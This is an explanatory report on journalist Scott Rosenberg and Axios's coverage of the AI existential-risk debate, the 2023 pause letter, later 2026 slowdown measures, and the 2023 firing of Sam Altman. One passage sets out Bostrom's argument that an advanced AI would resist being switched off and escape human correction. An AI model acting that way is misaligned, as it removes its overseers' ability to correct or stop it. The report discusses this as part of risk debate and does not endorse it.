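# Scott Rosenberg and Axios on the AI existential risk debate

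## Who Scott Rosenberg is and what the dispute was about

Scott Rosenberg is an American technology journalist and editor. He co-founded the online magazine Salon in 1995 and wrote books about software and blogging. He worked at Axios, a US news site, from March 2018 until late 2025 and became its managing editor for technology.

He was in his fifth year there when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success turned a specialists' question into a public dispute over whether advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk that it wipes out humanity or that people permanently lose control of their future. Some researchers and executives thought it did and wanted to slow AI development. Some investors and engineers expected enormous benefits and wanted to speed it up. A third group, which included many scholars of language and bias, held that talk of extinction drew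 attention away from harm that existing systems were already doing. Rosenberg ran the desk that covered this dispute for Axios, and he gave his own view of AI in a public remark in 2024 and a blog post in 2026.

### Career and books

Rosenberg was an arts critic before he moved into technology journalism. He spent a decade as a critic at the San Francisco Examiner, at first as its lead theatre critic, according to *Scott Rosenberg, Dreaming in Code* (bumbaugh, 2007), the opening post of a discussion with him on the online community The Well. At Salon he was the first technology editor, then managing editor from 1999 to 2004. He later founded MediaBugs, a service that let readers report errors in news coverage and seek corrections. Talking Biz News, reporting his move to Axios, also listed three years as executive editor of the environmental news site Grist, a daily newsletter for the business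 publisher NewCo, and articles for Backchannel, a technology magazine under Steven Levy.

Axios hired Rosenberg as technology editor. He later became managing editor, covering companies, products and policy in Washington and Silicon Valley, according to his Axios staff page, *Scott Rosenberg* (2026). The page still listed him in February 2026, after he had left. He wrote more than 600 articles in about seven years there, by his own count in *Glaze builds an archive* (Rosenberg, 2026), a post on his blog Wordyard. He announced his departure on the same blog on 1 December 2025, giving exhaustion and the grind of daily technology news as his main reasons. His next project was a podcast and newsletter on the history of the web.

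The first of his two books from this period, *Dreaming in Code* (2007), bears on how he came to think about technical promises. He spent three years, starting in January 2003, with a team of about two dozen programmers. Mitch Kapor, the creator of the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, was paying them to build Chandler, a personal organiser to rival Microsoft Outlook. They repeatedly missed release dates, and Chandler was still unfinished when Rosenberg stopped to write. Gant's newspaper review, also titled *Dreaming in Code*, quoted his remark that "There is no Moore's law for software". Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of computer chips doubles every year or two. Rosenberg's point was that the programs running on those chips don't automatically improve in the same way.

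Harry Lewis, a Harvard computer scientist, thought the book's real subject was why software is so hard to produce at all. His 2007 review in Harvard Magazine, *Talented Eccentrics*, dwells on one of the explanations Rosenberg borrowed from older engineers, Brooks's law, which is that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The people who are already behind have to train the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from 276 among 24 people to 1,128 among 48.

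Lewis liked the book as a survey of such wisdom but doubted that Chandler could support the conclusions Rosenberg drew from it. The team had started with little design specification and seemed to have no budget limit. Kapor was the main funder and chief visionary, and halfway through he also made himself development manager. A reader therefore can't tell whether Chandler went wrong because software is inherently hard or because its managers ignored well-known methods. Lewis also thought Rosenberg had grown too sympathetic to the programmers to be objective about what caused their troubles. That is a fair worry about any reporter who spends a long time with his subjects, and about technology editors, who also depend on access.

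In April 2002, before Rosenberg arrived, Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil published the terms of a bet on the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) states that Kurzweil bet a computer would pass by 2029 and Kapor bet that none would. The winner would choose a charity to receive the proceeds. Rosenberg then spent three years observing a man who had bet against one of the most famous forecasts about AI, but that bet is not evidence of Rosenberg's own opinion.

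Kirkus Reviews described his second book, *Say Everything* (2009), as both a history and a defence of blogging. Rosenberg had kept his own blog since 2002 but let it lapse when he joined Axios, so his personal writing about AI comes mostly from before 2018 and after 2025.

### What he wrote about AI before ChatGPT

The clearest early statement of Rosenberg's view came in June 2016, when technology companies were promoting chatbots as the next way to reach customers. At Botness, a conference on bots, he gave a short impromptu talk on the "fiduciary responsibilities" of software agents. A fiduciary has a duty to act in someone else's interest, as a trustee does. Rosenberg argued that people had once imagined an "intelligent agent" would represent its user, but the chatbots then arriving represented somebody else, usually a large company. He called this a problem. His argument is about power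 and loyalty, and it applies equally to weak and strong systems.

That April he had also posted a long excerpt from an article by the journalist Sarah Jeong about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist messages on Twitter. The bot makers Jeong interviewed said that designers should think through all the possible outputs of their creations and all the ways other people might misuse them. One was amazed that Microsoft had let an algorithm loose on unvetted data. Because the post consists of Jeong's text, it is evidence of Rosenberg's interests but not of his conclusions.

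From July to Thanksgiving 2017, Rosenberg was an editor at Backchannel and wrote for it almost every week. Four of the sixteen pieces he listed at the end of that year are about AI. One was an inside look at Salesforce, a business software company that wanted to bring "AI for everyone". Another was an interview with the head of the security company Darktrace about using AI against hackers. In a third, he returned to the worry from the Botness talk, warning readers to be careful which digital assistant they "hire" because firing one isn't easy.

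The fourth was his interview with Kate Crawford, "Why Artificial Intelligence Is Still Waiting For Its Ethics Transplant", published on 1 November 2017. Crawford studies the social effects of AI and co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. Two weeks earlier the AI Now Institute (2017) had announced its second annual report, which made ten recommendations and mainly covered labour and automation, bias and inclusion, rights and liberties, and ethics and governance. Rosenberg sought Crawford's expertise in how the systems that companies and governments were already using behaved.

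Judging by his own one-line summaries, none of the sixteen articles is about AI destroying humanity, an ordinary omission for a business and technology writer in 2017. Still, it puts his early interest closer to the present-harms critics than to either of the other camps. He also wrote that month that the Silicon Valley founder was "uniquely ill-prepared" for complex political, social and economic problems, another theme on the list that becomes relevant later.

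### How to read an Axios article

Mike Allen and Jim VandeHei, two founders of Politico, launched Axios in 2017 on the theory that most journalism is too long. VandeHei said in an interview that year that nine in ten stories either were not worth writing or deserved a tenth of the length. The Business of Content (2020), a podcast that interviewed Rosenberg, described Axios's news format as bulleted and just-the-facts.

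The bullets usually open with a bold label, and some labels signal more of the writer's own judgement than others. "Driving the news" introduces the event, and "What they're saying" introduces quotations. "Our thought bubble" is the plainest marker of opinion, since "our" refers to the staff. "Between the lines" normally introduces the writer's inference about a motive or consequence that the people in the story have not spelled out, though the inference may rest on solid reporting. "Be smart" introduces guidance on what to make of the facts, and the podcast's host asked Rosenberg whether that label was patronising or enlightening.

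These are Axios's habits, not strict rules. A line under "Why it matters" can express as much opinion as a thought bubble, and so can the choice of whom to quote. A writer who has only one bullet for each side of a dispute like this one has little room to explain the reasons behind a position and has to use a label such as "doomer", a common and often dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy humanity.

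Rosenberg wrote the blog posts and Backchannel articles cited here under his own name. It is unconfirmed who wrote the individual Axios articles on the AI dispute, so this report attributes their judgements to Axios, whose technology coverage he edited.

### The three camps

**Catastrophic risk.** Nick Bostrom, a longtime Oxford University philosopher, made the best-known case for this position in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine could far surpass people at nearly every mental task, and that its intelligence would not ensure humane goals. In his view, almost any goal would give such a machine reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, so people could lose control of the future through a mistake in its goals and have no chance to correct it.

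A column in the British magazine Prospect in early 2024 described the fear differently: an advanced AI might decide to eliminate humanity in order to gain power or stop environmental damage. That version is easier to dismiss than Bostrom's, in which the machine need not be hostile to people and only needs a goal that leaves them out. The weakness of Bostrom's case is its method. The interviewer in *Letter from Utopia*, a published conversation with Bostrom, admired the book's "meticulous, cosmos-encompassing thought experiments", but a thought experiment can show that an outcome is possible without showing how likely it is.

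Axios sometimes used the word "longtermist" for people in this camp. Strictly, a longtermist gives great moral weight to the far future. The philosopher William MacAskill reasons that if countless people may live after us, even a small chance that AI prevents their lives deserves as much effort as climate change does. Multiplying the probability by the number of lives, a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a trillion future lives equals an expected loss of a billion. The columnist in Prospect argued for humility because people solve distant problems badly, as many failures in international development suggest, and no problem is more distant than the far future.

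That reply works against arguments that depend on the trillion. It is much weaker against someone who expects the danger within decades, because a one per cent chance of killing everyone now alive already amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Many people who fear AI catastrophe reason this way, and "longtermist" describes them poorly.

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible. The organised form of this view is called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published its most prominent statement, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023. The core claim is that AI will speed up science and save lives, so delaying it causes deaths that faster progress would have prevented.

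In the passage of his manifesto that Prospect quoted, Andreessen accused his opponents of a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". The ideas he attacked there include "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Those terms come mostly from people who work on the everyday failings of technology, so he was attacking critics of present harms as well as those who fear extinction. His argument depends on leaving out the question of safety. Delay does cause deaths if the technology is beneficial and safe, but Bostrom's side disputes that it is safe.

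**Present harms.** The third position is that bias, misinformation and similar harms deserve the attention that extinction receives. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is one of its best-known proponents. She wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others. The paper argues that a language model strings words together by statistical patterns, without understanding their meaning, and repeats the prejudices in its training text. Many who hold this position also say that stories about all-powerful machines flatter the companies that sell AI.

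The Prospect columnist belongs broadly to this camp and gave a concrete example. In April 2023 the Washington Post and the Allen Institute for AI examined a collection of text from 15 million websites that Google and Meta had used to train language models. Among the leading sources were Google's patent database, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers such as the New York Times and the Guardian. The compilers had kept the most toxic sites to a tiny share, but the collection still leaned heavily towards the United States and Britain. The columnist expected this to shape what AI systems "know" and what they can help people discover. The analysis covers only the contents of a dataset, so showing harm would require further evidence about how the models behave. Still, researchers can inspect and count those contents, and neither of the rival camps has comparable evidence for its predictions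 about the future.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the first two camps to one family of ideas. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that people will outgrow their biological limits. Rationalism is a movement for better reasoning, and effective altruists try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Gebru and Torres meant the term as criticism, but Andreessen adopted it to describe himself.

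The grouping has some basis, because those who fear AI catastrophe and those who want to accelerate AI both expect it to become immensely powerful and appeal to the interests of people not yet born. Their shared ancestry doesn't show that either is wrong, though, and policy disagreements don't follow the same grouping. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about biased software can both support regulation that an accelerationist would reject. The person worried about extinction would restrict the most powerful models that companies have yet to build, while the person worried about bias would start with the systems that courts, welfare offices and employers use today.

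## The 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was a response to OpenAI's release of GPT-4, then its most capable language model, about two weeks earlier. Axios covered the argument that followed among the three camps and predicted that no pause would happen.

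### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, though most press coverage began a week later. It called for a public, verifiable halt by all key developers, to be imposed by governments if the labs did not agree to one quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic material, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

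Smaller models and products already on sale could continue as before. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using a limit on the total computation in a training run to decide what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4".

The institute's staff had drafted the letter with advice from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several campaign groups. Other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu also signed, as did Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of companies' claims about language models, and three researchers at Google's lab DeepMind.

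Some of the early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready and pranksters added people to it. This may explain why the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* reported more than 30,000 signatures on 31 March (Akhil, 2023), while the institute's 5 May copy of the letter gives 27,565.

### How Axios covered the quarrel

*AI's great "pause" debate* appeared on Axios on 30 March 2023 and also led that day's edition of Login, the site's technology newsletter. Peter Allen Clark edited the newsletter, which lists no author for the article.

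The Axios article's main claim was that the letter had divided AI's critics from one another as well as from AI's boosters. This was useful to readers who expected a simple contest between enthusiasts and worriers. Bender, for example, had warned about language models for years but rejected the letter. The next day, in the technology newsletter of the news site Semafor, Albergotti (2023) also wrote about factions.

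Axios quoted two people who were doubtful about a pause before it explained why anyone had signed the letter. Its reporter Ina Fried had interviewed both on stage at an Axios event. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, complained that there were "no literal proposals in the actual moratorium". That is wrong, or at best a loose way of saying that the proposals lacked detail, and Axios printed it without comment. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office, made the better point that there might not be a "single plug" to pull.

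Axios then summarised the case for catastrophic risk in two bullets. It quoted the letter's text but no signatory or organiser. The closest it came to quoting a proponent was a February blog post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was the most obvious target of the letter's call for a pause. Altman wrote that his company would "operate as if these risks are existential".

Axios covered the present-harms critics next, ahead of Altman, in three bullets. It quoted three words from them, Bender's remark that the letter was "dripping with #AIHype", but it did explain their reasoning. They thought ChatGPT was nowhere near artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, and that fear of a distant apocalypse distracted from present harms.

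Axios quoted opponents of any pause last and at by far the greatest length, with about 100 words from two men. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that Axios identified as industry-funded, said, "The sky is not falling, and Skynet is not on the horizon." He warned that stopping would let China gain an advantage. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that only governments could stop every team and that doing so would be awful policy. The newsletter edition left out Castro's sentence about China, which cut the total to about 70 words.

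Word count is a crude test of fairness, because a short paraphrase can represent a position better than a long quotation. The article represented the present-harms camp quite well, but not the letter's supporters, because it gave their alarming conclusion without the reasoning behind it. According to the article, they feared that an AI might acquire "the goal of destroying humanity", but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on an AI having that goal.

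In a closing "thought bubble", Axios judged that startup capitalism and technology investment made the necessary restraint "extremely unlikely". It thought government action was equally unlikely because Washington was gridlocked and slow to learn, and that geopolitics was pushing the United States to accelerate.

The institute agreed that the labs were competing but drew the opposite conclusion. Its staff believed the labs would like a pause but felt unable to take one while rivals carried on, so the letter asked all of them to pause at once. Readers of the article would not have known that the letter's organisers had considered this problem.

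### Was it a longtermist letter?

Axios wrote that the letter "roughly represents the position of 'longtermist' AI critics, like Musk". That description fits only in part, because the letter centres on four questions about what society should allow, and none of them depends on a longtermist's concern for the far future. The questions concern machines that flood people's information channels with propaganda, the automation of jobs "including the fulfilling ones", nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation.

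The letter's first footnote, on research into AI's risks, cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The institute therefore cited Bender's work in support of a letter she considered hype. The institute's newsletter of 31 March listed bias, disinformation, and damage to labour markets and the environment among the reasons for a pause.

Still, Axios had grounds for its description. The institute exists to reduce extreme risks, and the pause it proposed suits that purpose much better than it suits Bender's. A pause in training beyond GPT-4 would have done nothing about a biased program already screening job applicants. The letter's central request came from the critics concerned with extreme risks, though its four questions, read alone, might suggest a compromise between the two groups.

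In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the letter about their motives. Both were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and did the work for a course. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails brought 37 contributions. They spoke with 21 signatories in person and also collected written answers through online forms.

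Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A few shared the letter's concern with existential risk, but many worried more about problems already visible, such as misinformation. Most of the interviewees raised job losses. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because so many technology leaders were publicly saying that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to notice. He thought the industry's habits were bad engineering and asked people to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things".

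James Koppel, who trains software engineers, held the view that Axios attributed to the whole group. He argued that even a one per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build powerful AI. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, valued the letter because it gave companies some cover for being cautious.

Struckman and Kupiec admitted that their sample was very small and biased. It also did not cover critics who agreed with the caution but refused to sign. The interviews took place weeks after publication, when the labs had plainly not stopped, so signatories could easily say they had never expected a pause. The finding about motives is less open to that doubt, since signatories had no obvious reason to play down a fear of extinction after signing a letter about it. "Longtermist" is a tolerable description of the institute's remedy but a poor description of many people who endorsed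 it.

### The verdict after six months

Axios followed with *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* on 22 September 2023, though another reporter on the desk may have written it. The article judged that the letter's organisers had failed to get a pause but "could be winning a longer-term fight" to slow AI down. It argued that the letter had made it normal to express deep fears about AI, and that since then voters had told pollsters they were concerned, the White House had obtained safety promises from technology executives, and regulators from Europe to China had hurried to finish their rules.

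Much of what followed the letter might have happened without it, because ChatGPT was less than a year old and millions of people were trying it. Axios gave no polling figures from before and after March that could separate the letter's effect from ChatGPT's.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios he was "pretty hopeful" that a British government summit on AI safety in November would help slow development. Axios noted that this was a more modest aim than the six-month pause he had originally sought. Aguirre dismissed the White House promises as "not nearly up to the task" and hoped for American legislation in 2024. He also pointed out that China made companies get approval before releasing chatbots, which proved that a government could slow AI releases if it wanted to.

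Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had backfired. He said its authors were "virtue signaling" by implying that only they cared about humanity, and that this had damaged their credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed. Hoffman had a commercial interest, since a pause would have applied to companies like his. But his objection is practical and would still matter if the letter's warnings were correct.

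The institute's president, Max Tegmark, gave a third account in a Semafor interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). He said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. In March, however, the institute's staff had called a pause by the racing companies their "central hope". Tegmark may privately have been more doubtful than his colleagues, but his later account also makes it much easier to call the campaign a success.

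### The forecast in 2026

Three years later, support for slowing down had spread well inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Nothing ties it to the 2023 letter, but it suggests that Hoffman overestimated the lasting damage among developers. Like Axios, the signatories said the obstacle was the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

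Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then called for slower progress in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.

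On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic kept selling its existing products.

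Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining was much less than the institute had wanted in 2023. It bound one company, for about a quarter of the time the institute had asked for, and Amodei did not accept a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first and because he believed it could be built safely. StanislavKrym posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), and one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway.

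The delay probably bought very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

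Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low, but he expected a larger effect from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new leading model to help develop the next. If the company kept this up as progress accelerated, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. These numbers come from a model of events that have not happened, so the comparison between the two measures deserves more trust than either figure.

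The government had acted to restrain AI earlier in the year and more abruptly. In early June, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, credited a new executive order with creating a framework for regulation but regretted that it was not mandatory. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, described the department's order as a directive to halt foreign use of the models.

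Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework behind it. The withdrawal affected the use of finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones, so it was not the moratorium the 2023 letter asked for either.

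Axios was right on the question it addressed, and its forecast has held for more than three and a half years. The leading labs have not paused training together, and no government has forced them to. Congress has moved about as slowly as Axios expected. The law Aguirre hoped for did not pass in 2024, and Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that states were still leading American AI regulation in November 2026.

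The reasons behind the forecast have held up less well than the forecast itself. Axios treated investment as an obstacle to restraint, but Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Amodei argues that a reputation for caution helps the company recruit, and a firm in the lead can more easily accept a six-week delay. Gridlock in Congress did not stop the Commerce Department from acting under export controls, which need no new law. Those controls are also part of the international rivalry that Axios expected would only push the United States to accelerate.

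## The firing of Sam Altman as a clash between caution and speed

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company agreed to rehire him four days later. Scott Rosenberg published an explanation the day after the firing, when hardly anyone outside the boardroom knew the reason. He attributed it to a quarrel over how fast Altman was turning AI into products. But people who took part have since said, some of them under oath, that the main reason was that they had stopped trusting him.

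### Rosenberg's explanation

In *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing*, Rosenberg wrote that the root of the conflict "appears to lie" in disagreement over Altman's rush to popularise and commercialise generative AI, though he admitted that "we don't yet know the full story". The stored page has no byline, but the argument can safely be attributed to him because two days later Axios' *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* (2023) credited him with the phrase "a deep cultural rift", which comes from the earlier article's first sentence.

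OpenAI's six-member board included Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Bloomberg had reported that Altman and Brockman were on one side and Sutskever on the other. Rosenberg suggested that Sutskever, who was deeply worried about advanced AI, "may have persuaded" the outside directors that Altman was deploying it too fast.

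He then described a wider division between the "scholar-engineers" who had invented the technology, and who held strong beliefs about its "vast powers and massive risks," and the entrepreneurs and venture capitalists who had funded and deployed it. The two groups needed each other because research on large models had become expensive. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 Altman, who had run the startup incubator Y Combinator, set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take large investments from companies such as Microsoft. That money paid for the models behind ChatGPT.

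Decent circumstantial evidence supported this account. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, in the technology newsletter Platformer, noted that Altman was trying to raise billions for a new chip company and that OpenAI's recent launch of customised chatbots had reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Sutskever told staff on the Saturday that the removal was needed to make sure AGI benefited all of humanity, and some of them took him to mean that the company was moving too fast.

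But before the weekend was over, two executives denied that safety was the reason. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed a breakdown in communication. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that Sunday, wrote that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety".

### Where Altman fits

The terms "doomer" and "accelerationist" classify people by their beliefs about AI, while Rosenberg mostly grouped them by their jobs and what those jobs rewarded. He considered beliefs mainly when describing the scholar-engineers, and even they aren't simply doomers, because he said they had faith in AI's powers as well as fear of its risks. He left out critics who focus on AI's present harms.

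Altman's beliefs are hard to classify. In May 2023 he signed the extinction statement and told Congress that he would welcome legislation on AI, which put him near the people who fear catastrophe. But he also released ChatGPT, raised enormous sums to build stronger models, and was planning a marketplace for customised chatbots, all of which an accelerationist would have approved of.

Altman was a startup investor who had become chief executive of a for-profit company, so he clearly belongs with the entrepreneurs in Rosenberg's scheme, which predicts that he would release products whatever he thought about extinction. Money is a weaker explanation for his behavior. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023), to which Rosenberg contributed, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Altman had declined a financial stake because he worried about profit as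 an incentive in AI development. If incentives drove him, they must have been others, such as growth, influence or the need to fund research.

The scheme fits everyone else much less well. Of the four directors who removed Altman, only Sutskever was a scholar-engineer, and two of the others were entrepreneurs. The staff are a bigger problem for the scheme. Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon more than 95 per cent of them had signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman and Brockman returned, and a majority that large must have included most of the company's researchers.

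The employees' shares explain their behaviour better than their occupations do. Axios reported on 20 November that nearly all of them worked for the for-profit subsidiary and were looking forward to selling some of their shares at a valuation of $86 billion. The article described four centres of power at OpenAI: the board, senior managers, employees and outside investors. Unlike the picture of two clashing cultures, this description allows for researchers siding with Altman, a businessman.

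### Doomers, boomers and venture capitalists

The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* began with the difference in belief between "doomers" and "boomers", its name for the accelerationist side. It described Altman as sympathetic to both.

The Economist also saw commercial interests behind the philosophical split. Doomers tended to be rich early leaders that kept their models proprietary, while boomers were more often smaller firms using open-source software, which anyone can inspect and adapt, to catch up. Strict regulation could therefore protect the leaders. This helps to explain why companies lobbied as they did, but not why OpenAI's directors fell out, since they all oversaw the same early leader, whereas Rosenberg at least looked for a division inside the company.

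By the end of the month, press coverage gave a fuller account of the conflict between caution and speed, with Toner on the side of caution. *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), in the journalism magazine CJR, reported that Altman had objected to an academic paper by Toner as too critical of OpenAI and too kind to its rival Anthropic, and had allegedly tried to remove her from the board. CJR concluded that the people who wanted faster AI research appeared to have won.

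Sutskever's later testimony complicates that story, since he and Toner agreed about Altman but were hardly united in favour of caution. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, posted on the forum LessWrong, he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such an article, and at one point he supported removing Toner from the board. On the weekend of the firing he also opposed a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, though the other directors viewed it much more favourably.

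Altman's personality was a simpler possible explanation from the start. Gruber (2023), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, quoted a report that the directors who voted against Altman found him "manipulative and headstrong". Gruber thought that sounded like a typical Silicon Valley chief executive. Like Rosenberg, he preferred a larger explanation, and he leaned towards "a deep philosophical fissure" as the real cause.

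Axios returned to the subject in December with *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future*, whose author is unconfirmed. It described how venture capitalists disagreed about existential risk, safety and regulation. Marc Andreessen's firm had just announced that it would start donating to members of Congress who shared its enthusiasm for technology. Andreessen responded "Absolutely not" to voluntary AI guidelines that other firms, including General Catalyst, had backed.

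Axios then pointed out that the people quarreling were "all venture capitalists." It argued that their incentives were more alike than the feud suggested, and that announcing their values was also a way to market their firms to startups. That is a good reason to discount what investors say in public. The quarrel also weakens Rosenberg's November argument, because if people in the same trade with similar incentives can disagree this openly about AI's dangers, a person's trade is a poor guide to which side they will take.

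The December article described the firing less carefully than Rosenberg had. It presented "mounting tension" between Altman and some directors over "prioritizing business expansion" as fact, although Lightcap had told staff that the decision had nothing to do with the company's business practices.

### What the board's members said later

The board's original statement that Altman was "not consistently candid" seemed too thin to be the whole reason for firing him, so it was natural to suspect a bigger one. Axios' *OpenAI co-founders are owning their exit narrative with very few words* (2023) pointed out that the statement "didn't even say Altman lied", and that the directors had not claimed to have investigated anything.

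Later evidence suggests that the directors meant what they said. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers concluded that the board's statement was accurate. They found that the firing followed a loss of trust in Altman and did not arise from concerns about product safety or "the pace of development", which contradicts Rosenberg's explanation. They also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

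A committee of the board that took over when Altman returned commissioned the review, and OpenAI released only a summary. The finding that safety was not the issue suited a company trying to reassure customers and investors. But Toner and McCauley, who had lost their board seats and had good reason to dispute that finding, described the problem in similar terms. *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (Techlife News, 2024) quoted a joint statement in which they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

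Much more came out through a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk filed in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its charitable mission. On 1 October 2025, his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath about a 52-page memo he had sent to the outside directors before the firing. Sutskever began the memo by charging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He testified that he had thought dismissing Altman was the right response.

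He added that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". OpenAI released ChatGPT about a year before the firing, so his wish to replace Altman was at least as old as the commercial boom that followed. However, some employees had complained as early as 2020 that the company was becoming too commercial.

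The memo was weak as an investigation. Sutskever said that most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that he had believed her without checking with others involved. He called the board's process "rushed" and blamed its inexperience. These admissions make it harder to know whether the directors were right about Altman, but they don't cast much doubt on what the directors believed when they voted.

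At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, the other witnesses also talked mainly about trust. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" for the firing, only a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Murati said Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, though she had wanted him to stay.

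Altman rejected this portrayal. The jury found against Musk in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Musk's case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not establish why the board fired Altman. By the time of the verdict, Axios was also asking, in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control.

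### How much of Rosenberg's account survives

Speed and safety do come up in the testimony, usually in allegations that Altman hid or misrepresented something. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Sutskever's memo covered the same episode, but he conceded that he did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company was releasing ChatGPT without telling the board. She works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence warrants more caution than Murati's.

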